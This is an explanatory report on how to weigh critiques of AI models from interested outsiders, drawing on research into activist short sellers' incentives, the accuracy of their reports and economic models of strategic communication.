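# Judging and using critiques of AI models by interested outsiders: lessons from short-seller research

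## Outside critics of AI models and how activist short selling works

An outside critique of an AI model is a published claim of a fault in the model or its developer, from someone the developer neither hired nor chose. Many such critiques come from interested critics, who gain money, market share, funding or legal advantage if people believe them. Scholars have studied activist short sellers far more than other kinds of interested critic. An activist short seller is an investor who bets that a company's share price will fall and then publishes reasons why it should.

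Suppose a research firm publishes evidence that a widely used AI model leaks its users' documents, and the firm stands to profit if the developer's share price falls. A regulator must decide whether to open an inquiry, a hospital that runs the model must decide whether to switch it off, and a journalist on deadline must decide whether to report the claim. None of them has time to repeat the tests first. The firm's bet is a reason for suspicion, but it has no bearing on whether the model actually leaks documents. A reader who ignores every critic with a financial motive will also miss faults that someone found only because there was a profit in finding them.

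Part of the difficulty is that such a critique usually makes both an existence claim, that the model leaks documents at all, and a severity claim, about how much harm the leak does. An author can be right about the first and badly wrong about the second. A critique can also mislead through a half-truth, which leaves out a fact the audience needs. For example, the firm might truthfully write that the model leaked documents in 40 of 100 attempts but omit that its testers had first switched off a filter that every customer runs.

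### What each kind of critic gains

Short sellers are a small share of the interested critics of AI models. The table lists the main kinds and what each gains. The last column covers timing because a critic who benefits within days has less to fear from a refutation a month later.

| Critic | Gain if people believe the critique | How long the belief has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Activist short seller | A lower share price | Until the short seller buys the shares back, possibly the same day |
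| Rival developer | Customers who switch, or rules that restrict a competitor | Until customers sign or lawmakers act |
| Security vendor | Sales of testing and protection | Through one sale, or longer if the vendor wants repeat business |
| Litigant | Damages, a settlement or a court order | Until the other side settles, or through a trial |
| Campaign group | Donations, grants and members | Until the next round of funding |
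| Researcher | Press attention, citations, a better job | Days for the press, years for a career |
| Bettor on a prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens) | A payout, for example if a developer withdraws a model by a set date | Until the market settles the bet |

Rivals can be well-informed critics. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to US lawmakers accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. Alibaba's shares slid, according to *Anthropic Says Alibaba Used 25,000 Fake Accounts to Copy Its AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic competes with Alibaba and stood to gain if lawmakers believed the letter. It also ran the service in question, so it could see account records that no disinterested outsider could. Critics who stand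 to gain often have this kind of knowledge too, so their interest alone is little help in judging whether a critique is correct.

One critic can also hold several interests. In 2015, hedge funds managed by Kyle Bass bet against drug makers and then filed more than two dozen legal challenges to those companies' patents, according to *Negative Activism* (2020), a law review article by Bliss, Molk and Partnoy on investors who profit from falling prices. The first challenge coincided with an abnormal return (the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain) of about −12% for its target. Later challenges earned the funds less. A reader who knew only that Bass was a short seller, or only that he was a litigant, would have misjudged what he wanted.

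Security vendors and researchers can use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell a product's developer about a flaw privately and publish after an agreed period. Some companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws, and some add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. Coordinated disclosure suits short sellers badly, because giving the developer three months' notice could remove the surprise that moves the share price.

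Unlike all of these, an appointed auditor evaluates a system by agreement with the developer, using access the developer grants. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists questions that an AI audit should cover, including whether the system suits its intended use, whether it performs as its developer claims and whether its data are of sound origin. An auditor who works through such a list and publishes the scope and method gives readers some information even when the audit finds no problems. A short seller's silence about a model's training data is much less informative, because readers don't know whether the short seller looked. But an auditor who needs the developer's permission to keep working has a reason to avoid criticizing the developer, which is the opposite of a short seller's incentive.

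### A short sale, step by step

A short position consists of borrowed shares that an investor has sold and must buy back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. With invented prices, the sequence runs like this:

1. The short seller borrows 1,000 shares of an AI developer, for a fee.
2. She sells them at the market price of $100 and receives $100,000. She still owes the lender 1,000 shares.
3. She publishes her accusations, and the price falls to $93.
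4. She covers, which means that she buys 1,000 shares for $93,000, returns them and so ends the bet. She keeps $7,000, less the fee and the cost of her research.

Bliss and colleagues gathered 825 activist short-selling campaigns from 2009 to 2016 and found that the target companies' stocks had a mean abnormal return of −6.99% from the day before the announcement to the day after. Of the 51 activists with at least three campaigns in the data, 48 had a negative average abnormal return.

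Individual bets can still go wrong. If investors dismiss the report and the price rises to $120, the short seller pays $120,000 to buy back the shares and loses $20,000. Her gain cannot exceed $100,000, because a share price cannot go below zero, but her loss has no limit. She may also be unable to wait for the price to fall again, because as it rises, her broker can demand more cash as security and close the position if she cannot pay.

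A short seller's profit depends on the price when she buys the shares back, whether or not her accusations are true. Some people exploit this by publishing misleading negative claims to profit from a brief price fall, a practice known as short and distort. Bliss and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Joshua Mitts on almost 3,000 anonymous reports on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post their research. Prices dropped briefly after those reports, a pattern Mitts read as consistent with fabrication.

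A critic can profit from a fall in Anthropic's share price without borrowing shares. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and three days later the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes was advertising other methods in *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026). These included funds designed to rise when the share price falls, and put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a price fixed in advance. A critic who used one of these methods could truthfully deny having a short position and still make money from the fall.

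### What short reports contain

Activist short sellers set out their accusations in documents called short reports. In *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, Brendel and Ryans (2021) classified the contents of 351 short reports on companies with US-listed shares. The reports came from 25 short sellers who had each published more than one. About 87% of the reports raised a problem with the business, 65% with the accounts, 65% with the company's disclosures and 58% with its managers. Just over half contained an outright accusation of securities fraud. About a third criticized a product, which is the complaint in the data most similar to a critique of an AI model.

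Short sellers tend to make several of these accusations at once. In 84 of the 351 reports, the short seller raised every type of problem, alleged fraud and offered new evidence. Brendel says in UNSW BusinessThink's *Responding to activist short seller attacks* that activists commonly "make a wide range of allegations and hope some of them would stick". It is therefore often better to judge each accusation separately than to reach a single verdict on the whole report.

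New evidence appeared in 55% of the reports, typically from private investigators or from local and foreign filings that are hard to find online. The other reports relied on documents the company had already filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For an AI model, new evidence would mean fresh test results rather than a hostile rereading of the developer's published evaluations. Companies answered only 31% of the reports, mostly with a denial, and Brendel and Ryans found no company in their sample that simply conceded the accusations. They also point out that a denial can be in a guilty company's interest as well as an innocent one's.

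Investors react more strongly to some accusations than to others. In the data of Bliss and colleagues, the mean abnormal return around the announcement was −15.6% when the main accusation was major business fraud, −10.4% for accounting fraud, −9.2% for an ineffective product (only 42 campaigns) and −4.6% when the activist mainly argued that the shares were overpriced. The differences roughly follow whether the claim is verifiable, meaning that evidence existing when it is made could prove or refute it. A claim that a product does not work is verifiable, unlike a forecast that competitors will reduce next year's sales. Accusations about the past or present moved prices about twice as much as predictions did (−8.8% against −4.2%).

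### How the practice grew

Brendel and Ryans count an average of 2.5 reports a year from 1996 to 2009 and 35 a year from 2010 to 2018. The number rose suddenly, from seven in 2009 to 24 in 2010 and 48 in 2011, and no year through 2018 exceeded that. UNSW BusinessThink connects the rise with social media, which let short sellers reach investors without going through the financial press. The dates fit that explanation, but they might also fit a supply of tempting targets. Bliss and colleagues mention a study of 443 reports from 2007 to 2014 about only a few dozen Chinese companies with US-listed shares.

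The totals depend a lot on who counts as an activist. For 2009 to 2016, Brendel and Ryans count 256 reports, while Bliss and colleagues count 825 campaigns. One publisher, StreetSweeper, accounts for 132 of those 825 campaigns but only five of the 351 reports in Brendel and Ryans's full sample. The growth appears under either definition, but "the average short report" means something different in each study.

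### Why compare AI critiques with finance

Finance has hundreds of dated accusations from critics with a disclosed interest, and researchers can trace what happened after each one. An exchange may delist the company's shares, the company may have to correct its accounts, or the SEC may impose a penalty. Researchers can use these records to estimate a confirmation rate, the share of accusations that later events or official findings confirm. Hardly anything comparable exists for critiques of AI models.

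Even with good records, whether an accusation looks right can depend on when someone checks. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% that day. The company rebutted the claims and the price recovered, so by that autumn the accusation looked like a failure. The SEC still investigated and, Brendel and Ryans report, found violations related to issues Markopolos had raised. In December 2020 General Electric agreed to pay $200 million to settle. The findings and settlement fall some way short of proving everything he alleged.

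The financial studies also cover only the bets that short sellers chose to announce, presumably the ones they thought most persuasive. When Bliss and colleagues wrote, US law did not require investors to disclose short positions, however large.

The comparison with AI may fail in several places. The SEC can rule that a company misled its investors, but no official body issues findings on most faults in AI models, so a correct critique may never be officially confirmed. A company's past accounts stay on file for anyone to check, whereas a developer can change a model within weeks, so a tester who tries to repeat a result may be testing a different model. Many AI developers have also had no traded shares, so short sellers could not bet against them and observers could not use a share price to judge how investors viewed an accusation.

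That last difference is shrinking. Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba have had traded shares for years, although a flaw in one model has little effect on the share price of companies that size. Anthropic's share price depends more directly on its models. The company raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, trade in Hong Kong, where restrictions on selling by early investors began to expire in July, according to Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026).

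Others remain private. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Two Chinese developers also plan to list that year, Moonshot in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Euronews, *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, 2026) and DeepSeek in Shanghai in the second quarter at the earliest (China Money Network, *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush*, 2026).

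Where shares do trade, their prices may be too volatile for an observer to learn much from them. *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that Zhipu and MiniMax shares each rose more than 18% during trading on 27 November. Each rise was more than twice the average fall after a short seller's announcement.

An analyst can also recommend betting against an AI developer without criticizing its models. *同一机构两位分析师内讧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Felix Wang, an analyst at the research firm Hedgeye, advised clients to short Anthropic's shares within a week of the company's debut. He argued that investors were growing wary of financing data centres and that a shortage of computing power would hold back Anthropic's revenue. A colleague at Hedgeye who liked the shares publicly distanced himself from the advice. The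 two disagreed about what the company is worth, and Wang's reasons did not include a fault in Claude.

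## When profit rewards a true accusation

A false accusation is cheaper to produce than a true one, but it carries a higher risk of lawsuits and of losing readers' trust. Whether honesty pays better for an activist short seller depends on the size of those differences, which a simple formula helps to compare:

Expected payoff = (size of position × expected price fall) − research cost − expected legal cost − expected loss of reputation

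The price fall is the percentage by which the shares have fallen when the short seller covers. Expected legal cost is the chance of a lawsuit or fine multiplied by what it would cost her. Expected loss of reputation is the chance that readers decide she was wrong multiplied by the future profits she would then lose.

### The same accusation, true and false

Suppose a short seller has sold $10 million of borrowed shares in an AI developer and accuses its model of leaking users' documents. If the leak is real, she spent $250,000 on tests to find it; if there is no leak, she spent $30,000 on a report that looks convincing. A lawsuit and a ruined reputation would each cost her $500,000. She risks both even when she tells the truth, because companies sometimes sue honest critics and readers sometimes disbelieve them. She puts the chance of a lawsuit at 10% if the accusation is true and 20% if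 it is false, and the chance of a ruined reputation at 4% if it is true and 30% if it is false.

| Invented figures, in thousands of dollars | True, covers after two days | False, covers after two days | True, covers after six months | False, covers after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position × price fall | 700 | 700 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Research cost | −250 | −30 | −250 | −30 |
| Expected legal cost | −50 | −100 | −50 | −100 |
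| Expected loss of reputation | −20 | −150 | −20 | −150 |
| **Expected payoff** | **380** | **420** | **1,180** | **−180** |

After two days nobody has had time to check the accusation, so the shares are down 7% in both versions, about the average that Bliss and colleagues found. Her expected profit is $40,000 higher when the accusation is false, because lying saves $220,000 in research and adds $180,000 to her expected penalties.

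By six months, other people have tested the model. If the leak is real, the price drop has grown to 15%, and if it isn't, the price has recovered to within 1% of where it began. Honesty now pays $1.36 million more, entirely because of the difference in price.

In general, a true accusation earns more than a false one if the extra research costs less than the extra fall in price multiplied by the size of the position, plus the extra penalties for lying. A small difference in price can be enough. Even after two days, the true accusation would have earned as much as the false one if it had pushed the price just 0.4 percentage points lower than the false one did. Including a test that any reader could rerun in an afternoon might lower the price by that much more.

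Fixed penalties mostly deter people with small positions. With a $4 million position, the false accusation would just break even after two days. With a $50 million position, it would earn about $3.2 million, and the possible lawsuit would hardly matter.

A pseudonym removes the loss of reputation, which in the example raises the two-day advantage of lying from $40,000 to $170,000. Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, make the same point about pseudonymous short sellers. They suggest that reputation may matter especially to hedge funds, which manage other people's money and could lose clients.

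### How soon short sellers cover

In the EU, investors must report a short position publicly once it reaches 0.5% of a company's shares, so researchers can see when a fund exits its position. Chen (2023), in *See it, Say it, Shorted*, matched these reports from five European countries to 58 announcements by 27 hedge funds between 2012 and 2021. On average, the price fell about 6% on the day of the announcement. The funds' short positions peaked four days before the announcement, and the funds covered them within two or three trading days after it. Other funds, usually larger and older, started shorting after the announcement and held their positions longer.

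US evidence looks different. *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study by Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas of campaigns alleging fraud. In a third of the campaigns, the share price fell and rebounded within five days, as it might after a short and distort scheme, but in the long run those companies' shares did about as well as those of the other targeted companies. The researchers found no systematic sign that short sellers covered rapidly. The two findings may be compatible, because US investors can see only the total number of shares shorted in each company, and that total need not fall if followers add to their bets while the announcer covers.

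If Chen is right, many short sellers who publish accusations close their positions while true and false ones still look alike. A reader therefore can't assume that the later price gave them a reason to be honest. They aren't necessarily lying, though, since an honest short seller with little capital also wants to take her profit and move on to the next target.

A longer holding period could change that. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* models a trader whose disclosures can move prices although her trades are too small to do so. If she cares little about future profits, she would mislead investors whenever they believed her, so they ignore her. If she cares enough about them, she points investors in the right direction when she has real information, though she may still bluff when she has none. A US rule makes company officers and directors give up any profit from reversing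 a trade within six months. In Gelsomini's model, such a rule makes their disclosures fully informative, but it can also deter legitimate trading.

Waiting is expensive for honest short sellers too. The table leaves out the fee for borrowing shares. At 3% a year, the fee on $10 million would take $150,000 from each six-month payoff. The fee for scarce shares can be 30% a year, which would take $1.5 million, more than the true accusation earned.

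### Why publish at all

A short seller who has found a real fault could keep quiet and profit when others discover it, but the price may rise first and force her to close her position at a loss.

Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, argue that small investors get around this problem by publishing their evidence for free. They can't afford to push the price down by themselves, so they try to persuade existing shareholders to sell. In 124 US campaigns from 2006 to 2011, more people looked up the target companies' official filings after the short sellers published, and existing shareholders sold. The companies lost $14.8 billion of market value in total, or about $119 million per campaign. Going public is therefore a sensible strategy for a small investor with good evidence, and isn't a sign of bad faith.

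Chen's model adds larger funds that follow a small one. The small fund pays to find an overpriced company, bets against it and publishes its findings. The larger funds then join the bet without paying for the search, and their money protects the small fund against a temporary rise in the price. The model implies that the authorities could encourage this kind of research by checking accusations quickly. Prices would then adjust sooner, and large funds would have less reason to wait for someone else's findings.

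Lack of capital can't be the whole explanation. Appel and Fos studied 323 short campaigns by hedge funds from 1996 to 2019 and found no relation between a fund's size and its likelihood of running one. Experience of public fights did matter. Activist hedge funds, which buy stakes in companies and press for changes, make up less than a quarter of all hedge funds but ran nearly 80% of the campaigns. The activists that ran short campaigns were also nearly twice as likely as other activists to use hostile tactics at companies whose shares they owned. Appel and Fos suspect that such funds mind the hostility less. If so, the payoff formula leaves out the unpleasantness of a public fight, and some people who know of real faults stay silent to avoid one.

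The cost of betting may also filter out weak accusations. Ahn and colleagues assume that a short seller publishes only if her evidence is damaging enough to justify the expense and risk. They found that companies did worse after an accusation if investors had shorted more of their shares beforehand, and that this link was stronger where shorting was costly or risky. So although a large bet gives a critic more to gain from lying, heavy and expensive betting before publication has tended to be a sign of better evidence.

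### When readers cannot check the claim

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different response from the one the listener would choose, when each understands the other's aims. The speaker can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would exaggerate if the listener took exact figures at face value. She can still credibly report a rough category, and the categories can be finer when the two sides' aims are closer.

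Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A regulator wants a response that matches the severity, the critic wants one 10 points stronger, and both dislike large misses much more than small ones. By the rule in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), notes for an MIT course, the critic's reports can then sort flaws into at most two categories, below 30 and above 30. The regulator responds at 15 to the milder report and at 65 to the more severe one.

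The critic does best by naming the right category. If the flaw is exactly 30, she would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so she has no preference between them. For a milder flaw she prefers 15, and for a worse one she prefers 65. If she wanted a response only 1 point stronger than the regulator did, seven categories would be possible. If she wanted one 25 points stronger, her report would give the regulator no information.

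A short seller about to cover is less credible than any of these critics. She wants the lowest possible price whether or not the model leaks, and talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. Readers who know about her bet should therefore give no weight to her unsupported claims or to how alarmed she sounds, but they can still learn from her evidence.

### When readers can check it

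*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to claims that listeners can verify. A speaker making verifiable claims can withhold facts but can't lie. Most accusations against AI developers probably fall somewhere in between, since a critic can lie but may face consequences later.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied the case where claims can be verified. They asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, and found that the answer depends on the listener. A listener who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. If a critic's report of leaked documents does not mention the standard filter, this listener assumes that the filter was off, because a critic who had left it on would have wanted to say so.

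Other listeners draw no conclusions from silence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain that in Milgrom and Roberts's model an unsophisticated decision maker learns only what somebody tells him. Competition between the parties isn't generally enough to protect him, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. A developer that can prove the filter was off will do so. But if the critic is a rival whose own model leaks just as badly, neither company wants to mention that the whole industry has the problem, and a hospital might switch from one leaky model to another.

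Someone also has to find the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that it can be better to have two people investigate opposite sides of a question than to have one person investigate both. Beniers and colleagues explain that the argument assumes the decision maker can't base the investigators' pay on their effort or on the evidence itself, and so has to base it on the resulting decision.

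A hospital might pay an investigator only if it then withdraws an AI model or uses it more widely. She finds a leak serious enough for the hospital to withdraw the model. If she keeps looking and finds a safeguard that stops the leak, the hospital will change nothing and she will earn nothing, so she stops looking. If the hospital instead pays one investigator for a withdrawal and another for wider use, both have a reason to search.

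Beniers and colleagues add that the hospital could pay less in total if the two investigators worked in turn, because it could set the second one's reward after seeing what the first had found. But the decision would then be slower or rest on less evidence.

An activist short seller is a bit like the investigator who earns a fee for a withdrawal, except that her money comes from the stock market. The comparison is too favourable to her, because Beniers and colleagues assume that investigators can't forge or conceal evidence. It also holds only if someone works equally hard on the defence. An AI developer has the motive and the access to defend its model, but most companies in Brendel and Ryans's data never answered the short sellers' accusations.

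### Critics who mix truth with lies

The threat of a lost reputation is a weak penalty for lying when honest critics also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992) show in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* that if inside information is imperfect, the public can't easily tell a lie from an honest error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of it.

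Suppose honest critics are right 80% of the time, and opportunists, who lie when it suits them, are right 50% of the time. Readers who begin 90% sure that a critic is honest should be 78% sure after one of her accusations fails. If her next one succeeds, their confidence should rise to 85%. If honest critics never made mistakes, the first failure would have proved that she was an opportunist.

This requires the audience to have some initial trust in the speaker. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, explains that Benabou and Laroque's model has a single informed speaker, and that nobody would believe a known opportunist who spoke only once. She can be credible only if there is a real chance that she is honest by nature, or if she expects to speak again and wants to protect her reputation.

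Klumpp also describes how a trusted speaker can profit twice from one lie. The speaker knows that good news is coming, but sells the shares short and announces bad news. When the price falls, he covers his short position, then buys more shares at the low price and waits for the good news. The payoff formula includes only the profit from the fall, so it understates what a well-informed liar can earn.

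Incentives to tell the truth improve when there are enough informed speakers. In Klumpp's model, many traders have separate information about the same asset, and all of them make announcements. No single announcement moves the price much, so each trader does best to bet on what she believes and then report it truthfully. Readers still can't trust what traders say about how certain they are, because anyone who has placed a bet would like to sound certain. Applied to AI, this suggests that agreement among many critics is good evidence of a flaw if each has run her own tests, but ten reports based on the same test are only slightly better evidence than one.

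### Rivals, security vendors and campaign groups

The formula also works for critics who hold no short position if whatever they gain from being believed replaces the position and the price fall. A short seller can lose money as soon as investors reject her accusation, but most other critics face no automatic penalty when a claim fails unless someone arranges one, for instance by asking for a deposit with each report.

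A rival developer profits from an accusation when customers switch to it or when rules hold the accused company back. Its research may cost very little, as when Anthropic used its own account records to accuse Alibaba. The accused company can sue over a false claim in an advertisement, though making the claim in a letter to lawmakers carries less legal risk. The accused company can also retaliate by testing the rival's models and publishing the results, which should make the rival careful about accusing others of faults it shares. But these penalties don't necessarily grow with the gain. If a false claim delays a competitor's product by three months during a race for customers, the accuser's extra sales could be worth far more than any settlement.

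Contract length affects a security vendor's incentives much as the timing of exit affects a short seller's. Suppose a critique brings in 20 customers, each worth $30,000 a year in profit. If they all sign for a year, the vendor earns $600,000 whether or not the flaw exists. If they can cancel at any time, and do so after two months when they find the flaw is imaginary, the vendor earns $100,000. Vendors who depend on renewals therefore have a good reason not to invent flaws.

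Vendors that sell protection against attacks have less reason to be careful about severity. A customer who buys protection against an attack that was never likely will see no attacks, and may conclude that the product works. The vendor's error never comes to light, so the vendor faces no consequences for it.

A vendor's ranking of flaws may be more reliable than its rating of each flaw. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who tells the buyer only which is better. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so the buyer can believe him, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. Similarly, a vendor that earns as much from fixing one flaw as another has no motive to lie about which is worse, even if it exaggerates both.

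A campaign group may fear a lawsuit more than a hedge fund does, because legal fees alone could close it down even if it won. But a penalty that is about as likely to follow a true accusation as a false one reduces the number of accusations without favouring honest ones. The most obvious gap is the lack of a penalty from donors, who can rarely check a technical claim and may not believe a developer's rebuttal. Journalists and officials can impose a penalty by ignoring a group that has misled them, which matters most to groups that need their attention.

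On the other hand, many campaigners want roughly what the public wants. A group that exists to prevent harm from AI has little reason to campaign against a harmless model when it could campaign against a dangerous one, whereas a short seller can profit equally from either. The group is therefore closer to Crawford and Sobel's moderately biased critic, whose rough categories are worth listening to. Those categories are informative only because the critic sometimes uses the milder one, so a group that has called every flaw it found serious tells a regulator very little when it calls another one serious.

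## How often short sellers' accusations prove right

Researchers who followed up on activist short sellers' accusations report that later events confirmed about a third of them. The other two thirds include both false accusations and ones that nobody investigated, so the figure doesn't mean that short sellers are usually wrong. The table compares three attempts to measure accuracy, by Appel and Fos, Brendel and Ryans, and Kartapanis (in a 2019 working paper).

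| Researchers | Accusations | What counted as being right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Fos | 171 campaigns by named hedge funds, out of a sample of 323 | Later news or official action that fits the accusation | 34% |
| Kartapanis | Fraud accusations by funds, research firms and individuals | Confirmation of the fraud | About 30% |
| Brendel and Ryans | 351 reports by 25 repeat short sellers | Severe events at the company, as a stand-in for accuracy | Exchanges delisted 25%; the SEC took accounting enforcement action against 6% |

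### Verifiable accusations do better

Appel and Fos traced the outcomes of the campaigns in Activist Insight, a commercial database that keeps a timeline of events for each campaign. They left out funds that only called a company overvalued, and they didn't treat a falling share price as confirmation. They also judged whether each main accusation was verifiable when the fund made it.

About 23% of the accusations were verifiable, and these were about two thirds more likely to succeed than the others. Approximate success rates follow from those two figures and the overall 34%. If *u* is the rate for unverifiable accusations, then

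(0.23 × 1.67*u*) + 0.77*u* = 0.34

so *u* is about 29%, and the rate for verifiable accusations is about 49%. Both numbers are rough. Appel and Fos's regression puts the gap at 24 percentage points rather than 20, which would make the rates about 52% and 29%. With only about 40 verifiable campaigns, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 40 points.

The subject of the accusation mattered much less. Appel and Fos found no clear difference in success between accusations about fraud, products, finances and competitors. Campaigns covered by a major news outlet were also no more likely to prove right, although share prices fell about 7 percentage points further in those campaigns.

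Appel and Fos cite Kartapanis's result for fraud accusations, which is close to their own. *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), a note from the student investment club BSIC, describes what is probably the same study, with a sample of 159 accusations.

Brendel and Ryans recorded what happened to each accused company rather than judging each accusation, and about half of the companies (51%) suffered no severe event. The SEC took enforcement action after 6% of the reports, although 54% alleged securities fraud, so it acted on at most about one fraud accusation in nine. Kartapanis's figure is nearly three times as high, perhaps because an SEC penalty is only one of several ways to confirm a fraud.

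### What researchers accept as confirmation

In 2013 the hedge fund Kerrisdale Capital said that the chip maker EZChip was vulnerable to competitors. Six months later Cisco announced a new network processor, EZChip's shares dropped 18%, and Appel and Fos counted Kerrisdale's claim as a success. Nobody could have checked the claim when it appeared, so accusations counted as confirmed can include some that were unverifiable when they were made.

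The evidence for another of Kerrisdale's successes is weaker. In 2016 it argued that the healthcare company Adeptus had saturated its markets, was losing business and had unhappy customers. Adeptus fired its chief executive later that year and filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Appel and Fos counted this as confirmation because the events fit the accusation, though they acknowledge that the events could have had other causes.

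The hardest case to judge is Herbalife, which sells nutritional supplements through a network of distributors. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman called it a "criminal enterprise" and a "pyramid scheme". His fund, Pershing Square, had a $1 billion short position in the company, according to Bliss and colleagues. In July 2016 Herbalife settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, agreeing to pay $200 million to consumers, hire an outside monitor and change some of its business practices. The FTC did not call the company a pyramid scheme.

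Journalists disagreed about who had won. One article said the settlement largely vindicated Ackman, while a Wall Street Journal headline called it a blow to him. Appel and Fos coded the campaign as a success but admit the decision was partly subjective.

Much of the difficulty comes from giving a single verdict on several claims. The settlement supports the claim that Herbalife misled people, but it doesn't establish the more severe claims that the whole business was a pyramid scheme and that the scheme was criminal. Recording each claim separately would show one supported and two unproven, and would let readers decide how much credit Ackman deserved.

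Giving each report a single verdict also favours critics who make many accusations. The average report in Brendel and Ryans's data raises 5.7 issues. They suggest that a long list may protect the short seller against a defamation suit, since only some of the claims need to be true for a reasonable defence. It could also protect her record. If each of six unrelated accusations has a 10% chance of being confirmed, the chance that at least one is confirmed is 47%. A scorer who required only one confirmed accusation would therefore call her right almost half the time. Appel and Fos reduce this problem by coding only the main accusations.

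### Why an unconfirmed accusation may be true

Official bodies investigate only some of the accusations they hear about. Brendel and Ryans explain that the SEC weighs the likely penalty against the cost of an investigation before opening one. A real but small fraud may therefore never lead to an official finding, especially if the company looks ready for a long legal fight.

Companies sometimes investigate themselves and keep the results secret. They hire outside lawyers partly because legal privilege then lets them choose whether to release the findings. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, 14 companies announced such an investigation after a short report. The SEC later took enforcement action against four of them, and seven lost their stock exchange listings. An announced investigation looks like a bad sign for the company, although 14 cases are too few to estimate how bad.

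A researcher who stops counting after two years would also miss evidence that emerges later. The Herbalife settlement came more than three years after Ackman's accusation, and in Appel and Fos's data the rise in bankruptcies among accused companies did not appear until the third year. An acquisition can keep evidence from emerging at all, because a new owner has little reason to publish old problems. Other firms bought 18% of the companies in Brendel and Ryans's sample.

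A company's response doesn't show whether the accusations are right. Among companies that denied them, 49% suffered no severe event, almost the same share as in the whole sample. About 20 companies sued the short seller or threatened to, and half of those later lost their listings, twice the overall rate. Brendel and Ryans point out that a lawsuit can be a bluff, meant to make a short seller with little money withdraw a correct report.

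The share of accusations that are true could therefore be far from 34% in either direction. Suppose later events seem to confirm 10% of false accusations by coincidence. If they also confirm 90% of true ones, a confirmation rate of 34% means that 30% of all accusations are true. That share rises to 48% if they confirm only 60% of true accusations, and to 80% if they confirm only 40%. Nobody knows which of these three estimates is closest.

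A low confirmation rate for critiques of AI models might likewise be due more to how rarely anyone checks them than to how often the critics are wrong.

### Weak targets and damaging reports

Short sellers look for companies that already seem to be in trouble. A standard accounting formula for spotting likely earnings manipulation flagged 28% of the companies in Brendel and Ryans's sample, compared with 16% of listed companies in general. Someone who invented accusations against flagged companies would sometimes appear to be right, because troubled companies often suffer further trouble. A critic of AI could similarly appear to be right by accusing a new model of stating falsehoods, since every language model occasionally does.

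Appel and Fos ran a fairer test by comparing each accused company with a similar one that nobody accused, over the five years before and after each campaign. Relative to the comparison companies, the accused ones became about 4 percentage points more likely to force out their chief executive in a given year, a large increase given that the comparison companies' rate was 2.6%. Lawsuits and bankruptcies also increased, but average profitability did not change.

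These comparisons can't fully separate good research from a good choice of target. In the year before a campaign, the accused companies were already somewhat more likely to force out their chief executives, though that difference may be due to chance. Appel and Fos accept that the funds may have picked companies that were about to do badly. That would also take some knowledge of the companies, but it wouldn't make a particular accusation true.

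A short seller's report can also cause the event that seems to confirm it. Brendel and Ryans found that exchanges suspended and delisted some companies as early as the day of the report, using discretionary powers to protect investors. Appel and Fos cite research by Molk and Partnoy showing that shareholder lawsuits often rely on short sellers' findings. A lawsuit that repeats a short report's claims adds no new evidence until a court tests them.

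Even an official finding may result partly from the short seller's campaign. Bliss and colleagues describe how members of Congress and others pressed FTC officials to act against Herbalife before the settlement. Political pressure can start an investigation without creating the evidence that investigators find, but it means that Herbalife received far more scrutiny than a company that no billionaire had bet against.

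Findings about what a company did before the report appeared largely avoid this problem. In Brendel and Ryans's data, the SEC announced all of its enforcement actions after the short reports, but the frauds had generally begun earlier, and a report can't cause a fraud that is already under way. The equivalent for an AI model is a test of the same version the critic tested. A hospital's decision to stop using the model is weaker evidence, since the hospital may have acted only because of the critique.

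### What later share prices add

Share prices provide another check, because investors keep revising their views as they learn more. In *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports*, a working paper last revised in December 2025, Han and Lopez-Lira (2021) found an average abnormal return of −4.9% on the day of publication and a further price adjustment of −18% over the next 12 months. They conclude that investors initially underreact to the bad news in these reports.

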